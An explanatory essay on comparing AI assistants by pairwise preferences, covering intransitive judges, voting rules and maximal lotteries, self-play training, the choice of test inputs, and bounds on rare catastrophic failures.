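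The corrected A would then beat the original 100% of the time, while each version would beat B 50% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the corrected A to beat B 100% of the time. No Bradley–Terry scores fit either, because both versions of A would need the same score as B. A sceptic could reply that the judge is merely unsure whether A or B is better, and that fixing a typo doesn't resolve the doubt. The choices alone can't show whether the sceptic is right.

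Forcing the judge to choose hides the difficulty. If the judge picks at random, the win rate is 50%, the same as for a tie between equally good answers. If the judge always falls back on a minor quality such as length, the result looks like a strong preference. Offering a "no preference" option is more informative, but it still doesn't distinguish between equality, parity, incomparability and doubt. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) examines 57,477 Chatbot Arena comparisons, 31% of which were ties, and excludes the ties from its analysis.

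### How often do human votes conflict?

Under the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds are score differences, so if one score per policy can explain a record of wins, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A must add up to zero. In the example with three questions, they add up to about 1.1. Real votes almost never give exactly zero, because of chance, so the sum is evidence against the model only if it is further from zero than chance would produce.

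*Attention Limited Reward Learning* reports a test of this kind on 15,001 of the Arena votes, covering 32 models. The test compared the votes with 2,000 simulated sets and rejected, at the 1% level, the hypothesis that a single score for each model generated the win rates. This doesn't show that any three models formed a cycle, since win rates of 60%, 70% and 65% would also fail the test given enough votes. The votes also pool many people and questions, and the paper acknowledges that this pooling could produce the result by itself.

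Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found a more specific problem in 1.8 million Arena votes. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry scores predict. The figure was 1.26 for models of different sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for models from the same lab. Their explanation is that near-copies share most of their qualities, so voters decide on the few details that differ. If so, voters apply different standards to different pairs, and the result resembles the case of the corrected typo.

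The error matters most to a developer who wants to know how much better a new version is than the old one. It matters less for the overall ranking. A correction that roughly halved the error in the odds between related models barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

We can't tell from these votes whether individuals contradict themselves, because each vote compares just two answers. Evidence from other kinds of choice is fairly reassuring. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites experiments in which human choices, including moral judgments, were transitive once the researchers allowed for randomness in people's responses.

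### How often do AI judges contradict themselves?

Developers often use a language model as the judge. It can compare the same answers in every combination, which makes cycles much easier to count. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two judges compare models' responses to AlpacaEval, a varied set of instructions. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses AlpacaEval, with answers from seven models to each question. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare summaries by eight systems for each of 30 documents. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tests three judges on long answers to open-ended questions.

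| Study | Judge | Share of what? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Instructions on which three chosen models form a cycle | 4–8% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | The same | 21–23% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Four models | Trios of summaries that form a cycle, judged on coherence | 0.8–4.1% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Four models | Documents with at least one such cycle | 33–50% |
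| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama-4, Gemini-2.5 | Transitivity checks that fail | 4.7%, 12.2%, 15.3% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | Answers caught in a cyclic group | 68% |

Much of the spread in these figures comes from counting different things. Eight summaries contain 56 trios, so a document can easily have a cycle even when very few trios are cyclic. The figure from Yu and colleagues is high partly because a single loop can include all seven answers to a question. They also treat a verdict as a tie if it changes when the answers swap places, and their measure counts A beating B while both tie with C as a contradiction. If C is on a par with both A and B, the judge would produce that pattern without making a mistake.

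A judge that chose at random would produce cycles 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo did barely better than that. The rates may overstate the problem for newer judges, since all of these judges are much weaker than the strongest current models, and Xu and colleagues found fewer cycles with the stronger of their two judges.

A low average can hide bad cases. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) recommends the coefficient of consistency, which is 1 minus the number of cyclic trios divided by the largest number possible. Eight summaries can have at most 20 cyclic trios. Mistral Small, one of the judges in Gupta and Kumar's study, produced 17 on its worst document, for a coefficient of 0.15.

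With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, cycles were about twice as common among three similar models as among three models far apart in ability. One cause was position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. For stronger judges, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts gave 17–44% fewer cycles than showing the answers in a random order. Some cycles remained on instructions where the order never changed the verdict, and Xu and colleagues attribute these to the judge's own criteria. Allowing the judge to declare ties made cycles more common.

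The contradictions mostly disappear when the judge's verdicts are averaged over many instructions. Xu and colleagues found no cycle among their 20 models after balancing the order of the answers. But when they used each model in turn as the anchor, only 20% of the models kept the same rank. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o won equally often against each other, yet GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time. These win rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires two evenly matched models to do equally well against any third.

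The cause of the remaining contradictions is less clear. Chawla and colleagues had seven language models compare every pair among 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas, 50 cities and 50 isotopes. In nearly every test, the models violated the strong condition by more than random error around a single ordering could explain. Controlling for prompt wording and option order didn't remove the violations. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. *Do large language models rank moral values?* also reports that models' moral judgments often fit no single ordering.

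Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model has several consistent orderings, each of which determines some of its choices. A mixture of orderings often predicted the choices better than a single one. They interpret this as a sign of plural preferences, which is plausible for moral dilemmas. But one model's comparisons of city populations needed the equivalent of nearly five orderings. A city's population isn't a matter of preference, so the extra orderings must sometimes reflect the model's ignorance.

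Removing contradictions does little to make a judge agree with people. Yu and colleagues filtered contradictory comparisons out of the data they used to train a smaller judge. The share of answers in cyclic groups fell from 64% to 51%, but agreement with human judges rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Pokharel and colleagues point out that a judge could avoid cycles entirely by putting the candidates in a random order and answering every comparison according to that order, but its ranking would be different the next time. When they tested three models on setting priorities for housing and emergency care, Llama was the most consistent within a run, but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs.

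## Which policy should be chosen when none beats all the others?

Suppose three assistants form a cycle. A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 80% of the time:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| B | 40% | – | 70% | 55% |
| C | 80% | 30% | – | 55% |

The three winning percentages add up to 210%, slightly more than a consistent judge could produce, but the rules for choosing a winner work the same way whatever caused the cycle.

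Each assistant here loses to one of the others, so there is no Condorcet winner, which would be the natural choice. The Copeland rule picks the policy that beats the most rivals. Each assistant beats one, so all three tie. The Borda rule picks the policy with the highest average win rate, shown in the last column. It rules out A but leaves B and C tied.

When a Condorcet winner exists, the Copeland rule always picks it, but the Borda rule may not. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But the Borda rule picks red, because red's average win rate is 70% and blue's is 60%. Red's average is higher because everyone prefers red to green.

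One could defend red as the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) say that Borda favours broadly acceptable options. They also give the classic criticism that it can reward bland options over distinctive ones.

Many developers use the Borda rule without choosing to. They usually train a language model on human comparisons by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to people's choices, then training the model to produce high-scoring responses. If people compare all pairs equally often and each response can have any score, the best fit makes every response's predicted average win rate equal its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores put the responses in Borda order. For the three assistants, the fit gives B and C the same score and puts A about 0.41 lower. It therefore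 predicts that B beats A 60% of the time, although A actually wins 60% of their comparisons.

Halpern and colleagues point out that developers who first reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label get the Copeland ranking instead. They also note that a real scoring model can't score each response independently, because the same parameters produce every score. The model can even score a response below one that everybody likes less.

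### A random choice that no candidate beats

Whichever assistant we pick, another one beats it. But we could pick at random, with probability a for A, b for B and c for C. A maximal lottery is a random choice that no candidate beats more than half the time.

Against A, the lottery does 30 points better than half when it draws C and 10 points worse when it draws B. These cancel out if b = 3c. Against B, drawing A gains 10 points and drawing C costs 20, which cancel out if a = 2c. The probabilities must add up to 1, so A gets one third, B one half and C one sixth. The lottery's win rates are then:

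against A: ⅓ × 50% + ½ × 40% + ⅙ × 80% = 50%

against B: ⅓ × 60% + ½ × 50% + ⅙ × 30% = 50%

against C: ⅓ × 20% + ½ × 70% + ⅙ × 50% = 50%

No other lottery over the three can beat it either, since its win rate against a mixture is an average of these figures.

In a three-way cycle, each policy's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. C gets the smallest share, even though it beats A easily, because A beats B only narrowly. B gets the largest share because C beats A by so much.

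Germain Kreweras proposed maximal lotteries in the 1960s, and other researchers have since rediscovered them. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, call the same solution a von Neumann winner, after the mathematician whose theorem shows that one always exists. The theorem applies to a game in which two players each secretly choose a policy and the judge's preference decides who wins. Both players have the same options, so neither can have an advantage. The theorem guarantees that each has a random strategy, the maximal lottery, that wins at least half the time on average, whatever the other does. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, so in the colour example it picks blue.

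### Adding copies

A policy's Borda score depends on which other policies are in the comparison. Suppose someone enters an exact copy of one of the assistants, which ties with the original and has the same win rates against the others:

| Candidates | A's average | B's average | C's average | Borda's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% | 55% | 55% | B or C |
| A, copy of A, B, C | 43% | 50% | 63% | C |
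| A, B, C, copy of C | 33% | 60% | 53% | B |

C benefits from a second A because C beats both copies easily, and B benefits from a second C for the same reason. A developer who wanted B to win could therefore enter C twice. The Copeland rule has the same weakness. A copy of B would give A two wins and each other policy one, so A would come first even though it had the lowest average in the original comparison.

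The maximal lottery gives a policy and its copy together the same share that the policy would have had alone. If A is duplicated, the two copies split A's one third and B and C keep their shares, so users see the same mix of answers as before.

Near-copies are common in training because a language model can word the same answer in many ways. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that adding near-copies can distort the scores from standard training. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but someone still has to decide how to measure how similar two responses are.

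Maximal lotteries aren't perfectly stable under near-copies either. If a slightly altered version of A does as well as A against every other policy, it gets A's entire one-third probability when it beats A 50.1% of the time, and none of it when it beats A 49.9% of the time. This seems harmless when the two give nearly the same answers.

Other changes to the set of candidates have larger effects. If we remove C, A beats B, its only remaining rival, and A's share rises from one third to 1. Maura-Rivero and colleagues say that maximal lotteries are independent of irrelevant alternatives in a probabilistic sense, but C is clearly relevant here, even to the choice between A and B. We can, however, safely remove a candidate that the lottery never picks.

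Borda's dependence on the field is less of a problem when the field represents real alternatives. If the candidates are the assistants that people would otherwise use, weighted by how many people use each one, the average win rate is a sensible measure of how often a policy would be preferred to the assistant a person would otherwise use. The average is harder to defend when the field is whatever a model happened to generate or developers happened to submit.

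### What does the lottery guarantee?

Christiano arrived at the same solution while considering how to train AI systems on comparisons. If the comparisons contain cycles, training has no best output to move towards. He observed that one can treat the comparison as the payoff in a two-player game. If the training methods he had in mind converge, they reach the game's minimax equilibrium, which is the maximal lottery. He thinks it is the only solution that could be sensible when preferences come as comparisons, but adds that this doesn't prove it is sensible.

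His main argument is that no rival reliably outperforms an option that the lottery uses. For example, C beats A 80% of the time, but C beats B only 30% of the time, while A beats B 60% of the time, so C isn't reliably better than A.

This holds in general because no option wins more than half of its comparisons with the lottery, and the lottery ties with itself. So every option the lottery uses, including A, must win exactly half. A rival that did better than A against some of these options and no worse against the others would win more than half, which is impossible. Any rival must therefore either do worse than A against something in the lottery or match A against all of it, as a copy would.

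Christiano says this is basically enough to make him happy with an AI system's behaviour, even if the comparisons record only which option won and not by how much. But discarding the margins would change the lottery. If we kept only the majority winner of each pair, the lottery would choose each assistant with probability one third, and B and C would each beat it 53% of the time.

The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. An option meets it if, for each rival, there is some opponent against which the option does better than that rival does. A stays in the lottery, with a probability of one third, despite losing to C four times out of five. The lottery only ties with A, as it does with every option it uses. Its advantage is that no candidate beats it, whereas C easily beats A. This matters to a developer who expects customers to compare its assistant with competitors, but it is less clear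 why it should matter to someone who just wants a good answer.

The maximal lottery can also exclude a candidate with a strong record. Dudík and colleagues construct a five-candidate example in which one candidate beats three of its four rivals and has the highest average win rate, making it both the Copeland and the Borda winner, yet the lottery never picks it. A candidate drawn from the lottery beats it only 51.7% of the time, so the case for excluding it is weak.

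Like a high win rate, a maximal lottery's guarantee can hold even when every option is terrible. With only two candidates, the lottery picks the one with the higher win rate, so it can reject the policy with the higher average score.

Halpern and colleagues report how far a rule's choice can fall short of the best available response. Suppose each judge scores every response between 0 and 1, and chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model that multiplies score differences by a number k. The larger k is, the more reliably judges pick the response they score higher. When k is large, the best response's average score can be up to about k/2 times the lottery's. For the Borda winner, the worst-case ratio is at least about twice as large. No rule that sees only one anonymous comparison from each judge can guarantee a better ratio than the lottery does.

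By this standard, maximal lotteries make the best use of this kind of data, but the guarantee is still poor. If the approximation holds at k = 10, the best response could be worth about five times as much as the lottery delivers. More reliable judges make the bound worse because their choices show less about how much better one response is than another. A judge with a very large k picks the better response almost every time, whether it is slightly or vastly better.

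### From search engines to language models

Dudík and colleagues were interested in systems such as search engines, which learn from users' choices between two sets of results. They treated each policy as a single option in what is effectively a huge table of win rates. In their simplest method, two copies of a learning algorithm compete. The time and memory this needs grow in proportion to the number of policies, which makes it impractical for large sets. For their other methods, time and memory grow much more slowly, provided that a standard classification algorithm can search the set efficiently.

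They also tested how often a lottery is necessary, using simulated user clicks to compare 136 methods of ranking search results. The chance that a Condorcet winner existed fell quickly as they compared more methods at once. But in over a million samples, no lottery used more than five methods, and the vast majority used one or three. More than 99.9% of the lotteries included at least one Copeland winner.

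In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to language models. They replace the model that scores single responses with one that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. This preference model can represent cycles, and its predictions don't depend much on which responses people compared. They then train the policy toward a Nash equilibrium, where neither player in the game can gain by changing policy. With no other constraints, this means finding a maximal lottery over responses for each prompt.

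Choosing by lottery can make the result less sensitive to small changes in the data. For example, A, B and C could be three possible answers to one prompt. If B's win rate against C rises from 70% to 71%, B has the highest Borda score, and a model trained only to maximise that score would always answer B. If the win rate falls to 69%, the model would always answer C. The lottery barely changes, with B's share staying between 49% and 51%. In other cases, the lottery can change just as abruptly. With only two answers, it always picks the one that wins more often, even if that answer wins only 51% of the time.

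In practice, developers add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the one they started with. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the penalty also gives the game exactly one equilibrium. The result is a compromise between the lottery and the original model. Halpern and colleagues report that the guarantee about average scores still holds if one compares the result only with policies equally close to the original.

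### How self-play works

Training two models against each other can be unstable and takes a lot of memory. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove that a single model can play against itself instead, a method they call Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). If two identical learners start from the same policy and play each other, they receive the same feedback because the game is symmetric. They therefore stay identical, so only one needs to be trained.

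For a single prompt, each update follows this rule:

new probability of an answer ∝ current probability × exp(η × its win rate against the current policy)

Here η is the step size, and "∝" means that we rescale the results so that they add up to 1. One update for A, B and C, with η = 1, goes as follows:

1. Start with a policy that gives each answer with probability one third.
2. Compare each answer with answers drawn from that policy, counting a comparison with itself as a tie. A wins 43.3% of the time, and B and C each win 53.3%.
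3. Multiply A's probability by exp(0.433), which is about 1.54, and the other two by exp(0.533), about 1.70.
4. Rescale. A's probability is now 31.1%, while B and C each have 34.4%.

So far, the update has only followed the Borda scores, but the policy that the answers compete against has now changed. A, the opponent C beats most often, appears less often, so C's win rate drops to 52.5%, while B's rises to 53.8%. B pulls ahead on the second update. As B becomes more common, A starts to recover because it beats B.

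The policy can keep circling in this way, but the average of all the policies so far approaches the maximal lottery if the step size is suitable. Someone who stops training and keeps only the latest policy may get something quite different. Munos and colleagues designed their Nash-MD algorithm to avoid this problem. It trains against a blend of the current and original policies, and they prove that, in a simplified setting, the latest policy itself converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty.

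Swamy and colleagues use a simpler procedure for robots. The program keeps a queue of perhaps 10 to 100 recent attempts at a task and compares each new attempt with them. The share of comparisons the new attempt wins is its reward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on these rewards. The program finally keeps the policy that did best on validation data, although the theorem is about the average policy. The queue wouldn't work for a chatbot, because it makes no sense to compare answers to different questions, so a chatbot would have to generate several answers to each question.

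The experiments with SPO used simulated judges and no language models. With three options in a cycle, SPO came very close to the exact lottery, while a method that learned scores typically settled on one option. When the judge followed a fixed score, SPO matched or beat the score-based method. It also did better when the judge favored attempts in which a robot earned as much reward as possible early on but very little in the last quarter. But when the judge sometimes gave the wrong answer, SPO was noticeably worse on some tasks, probably because it had no learned model to average out the mistakes.

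Maura-Rivero and colleagues later tried SPO on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. They trained it to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 comparisons generated from imaginary people. In the example with five people, the model answered red almost every time after standard training and blue after SPO. When they removed green from the options, the model with standard training switched to blue, and the SPO model still answered blue. With a perfectly balanced cycle, the SPO model named each colour about a third of the time, while the model with standard training arbitrarily settled on green.

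The experiment confirms that both methods behave as the theory predicts, but it uses one prompt and three possible answers. It doesn't show that real users would prefer an assistant trained this way.

### Judging several qualities at once

A single preference may hide a trade-off between qualities. In *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2020), people compare policies on each quality separately. Someone then specifies a target set of acceptable win-rate combinations. The Blackwell winner is the lottery whose win rates come closest to this set against its most difficult opponent. With one quality and a target win rate of at least 50%, it is the same as the maximal lottery.

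For example, suppose a comfortable driving policy beats a fast one 90% of the time on comfort and loses to it 80% of the time on speed. We want a lottery that wins at least 40% of the time on both criteria, whichever policy it faces. No lottery does this, but the closest one uses the comfortable policy four sevenths of the time and the fast one the rest of the time. Its lowest win rate on each criterion is about 33%, 7 points below the target.

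Bhatia and colleagues tested the method with five simulated driving policies. Fifty people compared every pair on aggression, predictability, speed, conservatism and collision risk, and said which they preferred overall. One policy beat all the others on overall preference, so the maximal lottery picked it every time. Nine ways of weighting the five criteria also produced the same winner.

The researchers fixed two target sets in advance, and each produced a different mixture of the five policies. In a second round with 41 people, 66% preferred one mixture to the favourite, but 71% preferred the favourite to the other mixture. The result therefore depends heavily on the target set, which the designer has to choose.

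The successful mixture consisted almost entirely of the favourite and the runner-up. If its win rate were an average of theirs, it should have lost to the favourite. It probably won because the car chose a policy afresh every 18 time steps, so people saw a single drive that combined several styles, which they may like more than a drive in either style alone. By contrast, when a lottery picks one chatbot to write an answer, the judge sees only that chatbot's work, so the lottery's win rate is an average of the chatbots' win rates.

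The evidence for the mixture's success is modest. The reported p-value is 0.0298, but the hypothesis counted as confirmed if either of two mixtures won. Doubling the p-value to allow for two attempts gives about 0.06.

### Is it acceptable to deploy a lottery?

Chatbots already choose their words partly at random, so adding another random choice would be easy. People's experience would depend on how often the company draws a policy. It could draw once and give everyone the same assistant, draw once for each user, or draw again for every question. The expected win rate is the same in all three cases, but if the company draws once and gets A, everyone gets an assistant that loses to C 80% of the time.

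Variety in responses can be useful. Halpern and colleagues suggest that sampling from several policies could stop AI systems from repeating a small set of popular responses, which would help in creative work. Swamy and colleagues argue that a mixture of policies avoids leaving a large part of the population consistently unhappy. Someone who asks for help with a note to a neighbour probably won't mind that another person would have received a different draft.

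The argument is much weaker for the question about medicines. If one assistant says two medicines are safe together and another says they aren't, a lottery will give some people the wrong answer even when the company could have found out which was right. A cycle on such a question suggests the judges don't know the answer, and the company should consult a pharmacist instead of randomising. It would also have to check the safety of every policy in the lottery, since the average result can be good even if one policy is dangerous.

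A company that wants one predictable assistant could choose the policy whose worst defeat is mildest. In their worst defeats, A wins 20% of the time against C, C wins 30% against B, and B wins 40% against A, so the company would choose B. Adding exact copies of a policy doesn't change the choice, because a policy ties with its copy and a tie is milder than any defeat. The drawback is that A beats B 60% of the time, whereas no policy beats the lottery more than half the time. For most products, giving everyone the same assistant seems worth that drawback.

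Sometimes another option is better than either. In the earlier cycle over eggs, notes and medicines, each assistant was best on a different question. A lottery over the three would only tie with each, but sending each question to the assistant that answers it best would beat each of them about 79% of the time.

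## Which inputs should the comparison use?

Suppose assistant A beats assistant B in 70% of comparisons on coding questions and 40% on writing questions, and people ask about nothing else. If coding makes up a share c of the questions, A's win rate is:

0.7c + 0.4(1 − c) = 0.4 + 0.3c

A wins more than half of the comparisons only when c, the share of coding questions, is above one third. With 30% coding questions, A wins 49% of the comparisons, so B is better, but with 40%, A wins 52% and is the better policy. Anyone who reports that A is better is therefore also claiming that more than a third of the questions people ask are about coding.

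The mix wouldn't matter if A won more than half the comparisons on both topics, but real models often do better on some topics than others. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 votes from Chatbot Arena into 53 topics and ranked the models on each. The correlation with the overall ranking, where 1 means the same order, was over 0.93 for home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 comparisons and lost 30.

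### Where can the inputs come from?

The obvious source is a log of requests to an existing assistant. A company can compare policies on these requests to learn which would do better with its current users and their current requests. But logs from different groups of users can differ a lot. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), practical guidance makes up 14.7% of the Australian conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, compared with 28.8% in OpenAI's global figures. Australians may ask for less advice, or the people in WildChat may be unusual. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) reports that 18.5% of conversations in an Indian sample were about work, against 27% globally, and attributes the gap to a younger sample with more students.

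The inputs in a log also depend on which assistant people were using. If that assistant answered tax questions badly, people probably stopped asking them, so the log will contain few. A new policy that answers tax questions well would gain little in the ranking, even though people might start asking them again once they noticed the improvement.

Volunteers' prompts are easier to collect, and they show which policy the volunteers prefer on whatever they choose to type. But people trying out a chatbot don't always ask what they would ask if they needed an answer. About 30% of the Arena prompts that Jung and colleagues studied are about programming and AI. More than 1,000 are just greetings, and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those comparisons. Another 205 ask how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a well-known test of language models. Public leaderboards have other selection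 problems, but these prompts alone would make them a poor guide to what most companies' customers prefer.

Experts can write tasks that volunteers rarely think of, such as a difficult legal question or an unusual medical case. The comparison then shows which policy is better at the work the experts consider important. By choosing the tasks, the experts also decide, perhaps unintentionally, how much each kind of work counts. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) compares models on marketing briefs and ranks them separately for insights, ideas and "wild ideas", then pools the categories into one ranking. The pooled ranking depends on how many comparisons each category contributes, which may not match how often a marketer needs each one. The best model would beat the worst in only about 61% of comparisons, so a different mix of briefs could reorder models that are close together.

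A short list of tasks can also be too narrow. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) let evaluators at seven universities choose their own tasks for comparing pairs of robot policies. To build a reference ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for 4,284 runs in total. The 612 pairwise comparisons predicted this ranking better than a standard test with 17 fixed tasks. Part of this advantage comes from the design, because the reference ranking used the same tasks as the pairwise comparisons, while the standard test used different ones. Even so, the result suggests that 17 tasks can't represent everything people want a robot to do.

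Deliberately hard inputs help reveal how a policy fails, but they exaggerate how often it fails. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that language models' failures on mathematics problems cluster on certain inputs, and concentrated its sampling on those inputs to estimate rare failure rates with fewer tests.

We can correct for this oversampling if we know how common the hard cases are in real use. Suppose they make up 1% of real questions but half of the test, and A wins 20% of comparisons on them and 80% on everything else. A's raw win rate on the test is 50%. Weighting the two groups by their real frequencies gives 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 80%, or 79.4%. Without those frequencies, we can't work out A's win rate in deployment from the test. Weighting also can't correct for kinds of input that the test leaves out.

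For someone choosing an assistant for a known group of users, a recent log of those users' inputs seems the best starting point. Hard cases are also worth testing, with their results reported separately, because an average over an arbitrary mix of the two is a poor measure of preference on either.

### How can a good win rate hide a disaster?

Suppose A wins 90% of its comparisons, but on one input in a thousand it tells someone that a dangerous combination of medicines is safe. Fixing this would raise its win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. If A answers a million questions a day, about a thousand of those answers contain this mistake.

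A random test can easily miss the problem altogether. If a policy fails on a fraction r of inputs, the chance that n independent random inputs reveal no failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. To find what a clean test can exclude, we look for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

For small r, the logarithm of 1 − r is close to −r, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So r is about 3/n, which is why the method is called the rule of three. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a test with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

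| Random inputs tested | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | About 1 in 33 |
| 1,000 | 37% | About 1 in 333 |
| 3,000 | 5% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | About 1 in 3,333 |

For a 95% bound on a rate r, the exact number of clean trials needed is log(0.05)/log(1 − r), rounded up, which is 2,995 for a rate of one in a thousand (*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, 2026). For a 90% bound, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 2.3 (*SignalCount*, 2026). *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) credits bounds of this kind to Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983.

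Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would take about three million clean trials. At a minute each, that is 50,000 hours of judging. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that if harm is rare enough relative to the number of independent trials, a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however diverse the prompts are. A stricter judge that also counts borderline answers can help, because the counted events are then more common and easier to measure. However, this measures only the combined rate of borderline and harmful answers.

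A policy's outputs are also random, so handling a prompt safely once doesn't show that the policy is safe on that prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran the same prompts repeatedly and found that testing each prompt only once or a few times underestimates the risk of failure. The rule of three still holds if every trial uses a fresh random input and a fresh output, because the bound then covers both sources of chance.

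The bound applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs. It gives little assurance if users change what they ask, or if someone searches for a rare question that makes the policy fail.

### Should disasters have their own test?

In his 2016 essay *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano argues for treating such failures separately. He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we aren't willing to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. He judges a learning algorithm by the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none occurs. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) make a similar distinction between low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and average performance matters, and high-stakes settings, where avoiding the worst failures matters.

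A single win rate that gave dangerous inputs enough weight to change the ranking would be a poor measure of everyday use. If A wins 90% of comparisons overall but loses all of them on the one input in a thousand where it fails, those inputs would need about 45% of the total weight before A ranked below B. Dominance would also keep A from ranking above B, but it would do the same for a trivial loss on a single input.

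Another advantage of a separate test is that it doesn't have to wait for a bad input to turn up at random. Christiano assumes that during training we have an oracle, perhaps a quality analyst, who can examine any record of observations and actions and say whether it is catastrophic. The record can be invented. To count, it must contain a catastrophically bad decision, and the observations must be plausible enough that we could expect the system to handle them. In its ideal form, his procedure is:

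1. Search all possible environments for one in which the system causes a catastrophe.
2. If the search finds one, add the record to the training data with a reward of −1, and search again.
3. If it finds none, let the system act in the real world.

The number of possible environments makes this search impractical. Christiano instead proposes adversarial training, where a second AI system tries to create situations that make the first one fail. He hopes that if this adversary can't cause a catastrophe, the real world won't either. He says the approach has serious problems and doesn't expect it to work on its own.

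The method also assumes that some policy never causes a catastrophe, whatever its environment. A commenter on the essay objects that if the oracle judges only outcomes, an environment could produce a catastrophic outcome regardless of what the system does. So either the environment must have limits, or the oracle must judge the system's decisions. Christiano's requirement of a catastrophically bad decision suggests the second option, but someone still has to recognise such a decision.

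His argument suggests choosing between finished assistants by rejecting any with a known catastrophic failure and then ranking the rest by win rate. Random testing and adversarial search are both useful for the first step. Random testing puts an upper bound on the failure rate on ordinary inputs. An adversarial search can find a failure that random testing would almost certainly miss, but a search that finds nothing doesn't give a bound like 3/n.

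### What if a policy's answers change its next inputs?

In a conversation, an assistant's reply affects what the user types next, so two assistants that start with the same question soon face different inputs. Similarly, a robot that drops a cup then sees a different scene from one that doesn't. We can choose the distribution of starting inputs, but the policies help determine the later ones.

Suppose someone asks whether they can take a painkiller with their usual medicine. Policy A asks which medicine they mean, while policy B immediately gives general advice. A judge who compares only these replies may prefer B's because A hasn't answered the question yet, but may prefer A's after reading both conversations to the end, because A's eventual advice is about the medicine the person takes.

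One way to compare policies is to let each have its own conversation from the same opening and have the judge compare the complete conversations. In RoboArena, evaluators similarly compare robots' whole attempts at a task from closely matched starting scenes. The other way is to give both policies the same beginning, often several turns long, and compare only their next responses.

Comparing policies only on their next response can hide errors that build up over many steps. Suppose policy A makes an unrecoverable mistake on 1% of steps and policy B on 2%. If every shared beginning is free of mistakes, the two will look almost equally good. But A will complete 50 steps without such a mistake 61% of the time, and B only 36%.

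The comparison is more controlled when every model continues from the same conversation history. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, uses this design because pre-recorded user turns can stop making sense once a model departs from the expected reply. Live users can adapt to each model's replies, but then the two conversations may differ because of something the user happened to say.

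Who wrote the earlier turns of a conversation can also affect the result. *CONFETTI* (2025), which tests assistants that use software tools, warns that models can learn from the correct answers in a supplied history and so do better on later turns than they would on their own. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) found that on one type of task, models usually did better with a fixed history than with one they had generated themselves, apparently because their own earlier replies carried outdated information forward. *TurnFlow* (2026) gave models histories from other models' conversations, and their results became much better or much worse depending on which model the history came from.

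*TurnWise* (2026) found that having a weaker model write the earlier replies changed the scores but usually not the overall ranking of models. That is encouraging for someone who only needs a ranking, but a policy whose main fault is that its own earlier replies confuse it would still benefit from a history it didn't write.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replays finished conversations with the assistant's earlier replies changed, which shows how much a model's own words affect its later performance. The user's messages stay the same, so the method leaves out any effect that works through the user's reaction. In the painkiller example, the user would still name their medicine in the replay even if the assistant had never asked.

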